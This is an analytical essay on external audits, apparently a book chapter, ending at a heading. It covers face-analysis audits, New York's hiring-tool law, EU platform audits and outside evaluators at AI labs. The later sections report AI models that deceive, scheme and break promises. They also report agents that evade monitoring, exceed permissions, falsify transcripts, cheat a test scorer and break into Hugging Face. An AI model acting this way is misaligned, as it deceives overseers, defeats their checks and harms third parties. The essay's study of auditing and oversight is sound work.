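Outside researchers can buy a software company's product, test it and publish results that name the company, but they can't cut off its electricity, as the regulator in Gujarat could with a factory. A 2018 audit of face-analysis software took this approach, and the named products improved a great deal within months. New York City and the European Union have since made some audits compulsory, with much less visible effect on the systems.

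### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs were a poor guide to how such software treats everyone. In one, only 4.4 per cent of the people were women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. In 2017 the three products correctly identified the gender of 88 to 94 per cent of the faces. But Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men, while IBM's misclassified 34.7 per cent and 0.3 per cent respectively.

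Some of the African portraits were lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. *Gender Shades* checked this with the South African portraits, which were sharp and included people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

The auditors borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security. On 19 December 2017 they sent each company the paper with all company names removed, so that the companies had time to respond. In February 2018 they published the paper with the names included, and The New York Times covered the results.

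In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
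| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions by then. IBM released its version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that the audit prompted them than the timing alone. Meanwhile, the two companies the audit had not named were making about as many errors as the named ones had made a year earlier.

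### How much did naming the companies achieve?

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have been improving, which weakens the comparison. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points, the smallest improvement among the named companies. To have improved as much, Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 49 per cent in 2017, roughly the same as random guessing, so it is unlikely to have done so. The argument is weaker for Kairos, which would have needed to start at about 40 per cent.

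The named and unnamed companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large firms with public demonstrations of their software, and the follow-up added Amazon because police forces were using its product. The ACLU had already named Amazon publicly when it published its own test of the company's system in July 2018, but this was less than a month before the follow-up, so Amazon had little time to retrain anything. Because there were only five companies and the named ones were not chosen at random, the comparison supports an effect of public naming but can't show how large it was.

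The auditors also had some connection to what they were judging. Buolamwini worked on both studies, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* describes Gebru as a Microsoft researcher. These connections matter less than they would in an audit based on the auditor's opinion, because other people could rebuild the photograph collection and repeat the test. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found, but IBM counted only the guesses about which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

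The improvement was also narrow, since it was in software that guesses a person's sex. The US government's 2019 test still found large racial gaps in software that matches faces to names. IBM tried to fix its training data by assembling a more diverse set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but the people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition.

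### The decisions about police customers

A more accurate face-recognition system isn't necessarily less harmful. It could lead to fewer wrongful arrests but also make it easier for police to track people at a protest. Several critics wanted companies to stop selling it to the police altogether.

In June 2020, during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM announced that it was leaving the general face-recognition business. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law on it.

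These decisions have partly lasted. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 without an end date. In January 2024 a US Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use the same Amazon product, though Amazon denied relaxing the pause. Microsoft wrote its ban into its terms of service and in 2024 added a similar one for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. IBM, however, signed a contract in 2023 to supply the British Home Office with a biometric system that includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 announcement, which concerned mass surveillance and "general purpose" products.

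Gender Shades contributed to the halt, but probably only a little. Critics of police face recognition, including Amazon shareholders, civil rights groups and Senator Kamala Harris, had cited it in letters. But the companies acted more than two years after the audit and within days of each other, at the height of a national protest movement. Police departments could still buy face recognition from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI.

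In 2022, Microsoft began to withdraw the feature that guessed a person's sex, which bears more directly on the audit, along with those that guessed age and emotion. On the ladder of outcomes, the sex-guessing feature counts as a reform in 2018 and a termination in 2022.

### What uninvited auditors can't reach

Buolamwini and Gebru could do this because the companies sold access to any software developer. An outsider usually can't test the software that sorts job applications, since only the employer and the vendor see the scores. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) also describe legal barriers. Researchers often need to collect data automatically, which many websites forbid in their terms of service, and auditors have feared prosecution under the main US law against computer crime. A federal court held in 2020 that breaking a website's terms for research was not a crime under that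 law, but auditors remained worried.

Farley and Lansang conclude that governments should require audits by professionals who follow set standards. New York City had already tried part of this.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to choose among candidates for a job in the city must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

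The test is simple. For each group of applicants, the auditor divides the number whom the software selected by the number who applied, which gives a selection rate. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
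| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

An auditor who compared only men with women would find rates of 50 and 42.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.85. Comparing white with Black applicants also gives 0.85. The low figure for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the law requires and as Gender Shades did with faces.

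Under the "four-fifths rule", a convention that American employers follow closely, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and invites scrutiny. Local Law 144 does not set this or any other pass mark, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 and changes nothing has complied with the law. The ratio also does not measure whether the software picks good workers, and a tool that chose at random would score close to 1.0.

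Auditors could do the calculations easily but had trouble getting the data. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports interviews with people in the new auditing trade, who often had to get figures from reluctant vendors. Many employers had not recorded applicants' race or sex. One assumed that half of the people at every stage were women. If an auditor accepted that assumption, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 1.0 whatever the software did.

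### How an employer could decide that the law did not apply

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer that gives hiring software's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and CV 30 per cent each, must have an audit. If it changes the weights to 30 per cent for the score and 40 per cent for the interview, it no longer needs one, even though the software and the applicants are the same. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether the audit requirement applies to them.

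For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each site. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such software, may have decided that theirs isn't covered, or may have posted an audit report where the researchers couldn't find it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The study therefore measures how many employers visibly complied, but outsiders could not determine how many were required to.

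The number of public audits later rose, but not by much. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had one.

### Why the published ratios looked so good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. This could mean that hiring software is mostly fair, but auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the software in the city. The pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but *Null Compliance* could not prove that they were.

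An employer has good reason to hide poor audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a rejected applicant could use a low ratio on a public website as evidence in a discrimination suit. Suppose, for illustration, that posting a ratio of 0.70 raises the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by 14 percentage points. Posting then costs the employer $280,000 on average. If the chance of the maximum fine for not posting is 2 per cent, not posting costs about $11,000 on average.

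In the payoff model, an audit encourages reform by making a forced stop more likely. Under this law, an audit did this only if the employer published it, and withholding it was an easier way to avoid the risk than reforming. The law mostly protected applicants whose employers had few problems to disclose.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of writing.

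New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who runs a standing audit office, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors looked at 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one, as reported in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

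Those 17 are possible violations, because the Comptroller's staff could not see inside the companies either. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble when an employer disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit. Applicants also most need help in these cases.

DiNapoli made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. As Comptroller, he can recommend changes but not order them. The department he audited had barely used its power to fine, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to fix anything.

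The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers that stopped using the tools even without enforcement. One company told the researchers in 2023 that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Auditors also told Groves that some clients had adopted better practices generally. But employers that dropped the software did so to avoid an audit, regardless of what it would have found, so they may have dropped fair tools as well as biased ones. Nobody has measured whether the people who took over the screening discriminated less than the software had.

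### Yearly audits of very large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints, explaining why it removed a post, and assessing the risks that its service creates for society.

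The platform hires the auditor, but the Act restricts their relationship more than New York does. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, may not sell it such services for 12 months after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

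The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Most overall opinions were negative in the first round of reports, which platforms published around the end of November 2024.

A platform can meet nearly all of its duties and still get a "negative" overall opinion. If it had 50 duties and an independent 97 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only about 22 per cent of the time (0.97⁵⁰). A second round of reports followed in late 2025, but the overall opinion is a poor way to compare the two years, because a platform could fix nine failings out of ten and get "negative" both times. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, though some are also hard to interpret. Groves mentions that researchers find it unclear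 when a risk becomes "systemic", the kind the Act requires platforms to assess.

The platforms had chosen and paid the auditors who wrote the first-round opinions. In Gujarat, the same arrangement led auditors to pass factories that were breaking the law. The European auditors may have been more candid because a regulator would read their work, or because a negative opinion did the client little harm.

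A platform that receives any audit opinion other than "positive" has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do about each one. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative. The one-month deadline applies only to this report, while the auditor suggests a timetable for the repairs. The next year's audit provides a check on the repairs, which is more follow-up than Local Law 144 offers. The platform must also publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit, with confidential parts removed.

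### Changes that came from the regulator

There is no well-documented case of a platform withdrawing a service because of one of these audits. Platforms reply to the audits by promising smaller changes, but these replies are the platforms' own accounts, and many of the changes may already have been under way.

The clearest withdrawal under the Act happened without an audit. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos, in France and Spain. On 22 April the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened a case, objecting that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. It also threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and on 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The first audit reports appeared more than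 three months later.

LinkedIn made a smaller change that June. Campaign groups, acting without an invitation from the company, had complained that advertisers could target people by the discussion groups they joined, which might reveal their religion or politics. The Commission, which had the power to fine LinkedIn, asked it for information, and LinkedIn disabled the feature.

The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, also originated outside the audit system. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier and issued preliminary findings in July 2024 without waiting for the audits, though they may have helped its staff since then.

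### A duty to be audited and a duty to change

Local Law 144 lets New York City punish an employer for hiding an impact ratio of 0.70, but not for the low ratio itself. Other discrimination laws do apply, but someone has to bring a case. Applicants can still sue, but the threat of a federal case has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, which an impact ratio can reveal, rather than on intent.

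The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to be audited and, separately, to reduce the serious risks they identify. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to reduce those risks. A negative audit opinion does not establish a breach, so the Commission has to prove one itself, and the platform may already have explained why it rejected the auditor's advice. An audit can save the Commission time, but the platform risks a fine only if the Commission decides to act.

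Gender Shades shows that a company may change without either duty. The repair cost the companies fairly little, since retraining on better data also gave them a more accurate product to sell. The audit also compared rivals on the same test, so customers could see which one performed worst. New York has no central register of audits, so an applicant would have to search each employer's website to make such a comparison.

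The New York law also puts the duty on employers, most of which rent their hiring tools and cannot retrain them, whereas Microsoft could retrain its own software after a bad result. These employers can change how much weight they give the score, switch vendors or stop using the tool. An early version of the law would have covered vendors, but the city moved the duty to employers, which Groves attributes to lobbying by large employers and vendors. Requiring employers to correct biased software would therefore have worked only indirectly, by giving them a reason to reject vendors that refused to fix it.

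Farley and Lansang describe a more extensive, hypothetical audit, in which an auditor finds that an insurer's software overcharges some neighbourhoods because its accident data are out of date. The auditor traces the fault, introduces controls into the company's systems, and checks in later audits that prices have fallen. The auditor would need access to the vendor's data and the authority to have the controls installed. New York's auditors often lacked the data and never had the authority. In Europe, auditors can recommend a fix, but the platform can refuse it until the Commission takes up the case.

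## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers for its o3 model in 2025 included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. They received both early versions and final candidates, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

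AI companies have fixed some of the problems that outsiders found. But OpenAI's largest safety decisions of 2026, such as pausing training and shelving a model, followed accidents or its own tests.

### Repairs that companies credit to outsiders

The clearest objection before a release came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, because that version deceived people more than any other model Apollo had studied. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the finished model. It wrote that findings like these were partly why it had changed the model's training, and that the extreme behaviour had become rare. Anthropic had also noticed similar behaviour itself, so the change was not due to Apollo alone, and the evidence that it worked comes from Anthropic.

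Government testers have also prompted repairs. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says some of them led to engineering changes.

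Apollo and OpenAI then worked together on "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Apollo acted more as a collaborator than an auditor in this case, because it helped to develop the training as well as measure the scheming.

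Many findings change only what the public knows. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in pre-release tests GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 but would still break explicit promises and submit false measurements to auditors. OpenAI published a summary and released the model. Sometimes outside evaluators mostly confirm the company's account. After OpenAI disclosed a training mistake that might have taught some models to hide their reasoning, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the damage.

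Evaluators often have too little time to find much. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its public release in September 2026 and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four. The field's voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

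Outside testing can also do harm. ITPro reported that misconfigurations from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended their agents to work separately, in many cases without internet access. On 12 May one agent left a message for others, and two weeks later another reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. They closed some gaps, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests, in which the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

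The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own network on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July. This chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

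Testing before release could hardly have prevented the attack, because the model behind most of it was for internal use only. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates Apollo's pre-release assessment of Sol to 9 July, the day after the agents began the cybersecurity tests.

METR had already tried reviewing companies instead of products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the review periodically, whether or not a release is due. But the first round ended before OpenAI began training the model that led the break-in, so even a review every six months could have missed it.

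TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers stationed permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. This is possible, but OpenAI's own staff had seen the early signs in May. To prevent it, an outsider would have had to hear about those signs, recognise the danger, and reach somebody with the power to stop the tests.

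### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved, and limited the investigation mainly to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, read more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

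The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. Auditors of AI systems rely heavily on such transcripts, so they now have to consider whether the system under review has altered the evidence.

The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. The investigators also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone.

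The subjects that OpenAI excluded matter more than the redactions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation or its planned remedies. Their report therefore gave the public a much better account of the attack, but no independent judgement on why OpenAI missed the warnings or whether its remedies would work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by contrast, spent much of its report on NASA's management.

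One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

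In a second review, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents evade monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

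This is one of the best-documented cases of an outside finding followed by a repair, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs when they published on 22 October. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary omits something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

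### What prompted the pauses

| OpenAI's decision, 2026 | What prompted it | Outsiders' part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrew an unreleased model from internal use, July | Its own observations of the model | None reported |
| Quarantined the model behind the break-in and delayed training runs, July–August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first; evaluators reported later |
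| Paused work with its most capable models, late September | Incidents involving its agents | None reported |
| Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Its own tests | None reported |

The July withdrawal was a voluntary safety measure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who described the model as "well loved" and said that taking it down for further testing had slowed internal work.

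After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The monitoring review had ended on 11 August, a week before OpenAI announced the pause, so the evaluators' findings may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI describes the delays as a response to the incident.

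The causes of the September pause are less clear. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, drawing on the Associated Press, connects the pause to agents that had behaved unpredictably on US government websites. OpenAI's report also described a newer incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. In either case, the company was responding to its own agents' behavior. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

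The record therefore shows that outside evaluators play a modest part at OpenAI. They inform the company's decisions, and they have prompted repairs that required fairly little of the company. The decisions that required more followed events it could not deny or results it had obtained itself. The payoff model would predict this pattern if an evaluator's report did little to raise the chance of a forced stop, while an attack on another company raised it a great deal.

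However, the public record may understate the evaluators' influence, since a company can delay a model privately after an outsider's warning. It may also overstate the effect of the company's own tests, since outsiders know about the model that OpenAI shelved but not how many others it released after similar results.

### Promises of employee-like access

The break-in led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise that outsiders would work inside their companies. In mid-September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. The White House document that both companies signed later that month covers access in less detail.

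Accenture has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. It therefore does not qualify as a third-party audit body, and a critical report might harm a product it is helping to sell. Its evaluators may still be honest, but readers would have reason to discount a favourable report. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

METR carried out an embedded assessment in March, before Accenture's. Outsiders' work at Anthropic has also affected public debate. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentions a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. The report increased concern about AI systems that build their successors.

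### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. Wang had helped organise an open letter asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

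Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

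Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. The accusation against Wang concerned an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

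OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also said there was a significant breach of trust that the researchers' letter did not mention, but it did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR, in a story republished by KJZZ, that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

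The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The company has not described the most serious misconduct it alleges, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an investigator something useful.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with these outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, which makes the rules for employees a better test of its sincerity.

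Those rules matter because an evaluator often needs a tip from an employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a company's 500 researchers know about a serious fault. An evaluator who interviews 20 researchers at random has about a 19 per cent chance of meeting one of the five. If each of the five independently has a 30 per cent chance of approaching the evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 23 per cent. Even a fair dismissal would have this effect if staff believed that contact with evaluators was dangerous.

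### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Does OpenAI pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Yes |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; how well its monitors detect misbehaviour | No, though METR may accept computing credits |
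| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are adequate | No, though Transluce may accept computing credits |

METR has the most freedom of the four. It can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, although the scope of its second assessment was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Goodfire looks more like a contractor, because OpenAI pays it and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

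Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, testing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their written reasoning would reveal an attempt.

These claims are specific enough that an assessor could find one false, unlike a general statement that a model is safe. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Within those limits, Apollo can see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

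Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore can't count on speaking to them in confidence.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

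Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in their October summary. Other researchers may still be unable to check Apollo's reasoning if the evidence is missing.

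If Apollo and OpenAI's managers disagree, the company's Safety and Security Committee can read the full reports and speak to the assessors directly. The committee oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is not an outside arbiter, but it lets the assessors bypass the managers. The nuclear industry's inspectors similarly bypassed managers at Peach Bottom, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

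Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This study is the part of the programme most likely to show whether evaluations change decisions. Transluce would need records of models OpenAI released despite poor results as well as those it held back.

### Comparing the terms with the promise

Critics compared these agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where ordinary employees would see their colleagues' concerns. Korbak called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

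Apollo also thinks that a fully independent assessment requires as much access as an employee has, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. A model may do well in a test of whether it resists being switched off, but an assessor needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to pass.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its White House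 commitments, which are easier to meet than Altman's promise.

The critics are right that the published terms fall short of employee-like access, because OpenAI controls whom Apollo can interview and can narrow what Apollo sees. But six people for four months is far more access than SecureBio's four days. Mowshowitz criticises the terms but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

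### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI the same week as the announcement. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The lawsuit could give the state access that the assessors lack. OpenAI can decline to let Apollo interview an employee, but a court can order that employee to testify. A court can also order a company to hand over records, as the High Court did in the Horizon case. If the judge finds that OpenAI broke the law, the company may have to change its conduct, but it can reject any of its four assessors' recommendations.

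## What access and independence an AI auditor needs

"Employee-like access" is a vague standard because an AI company's employees do not all see the same things. Starting with the claim an auditor has to test makes it easier to decide what the auditor should see.

### Matching the access to the claim

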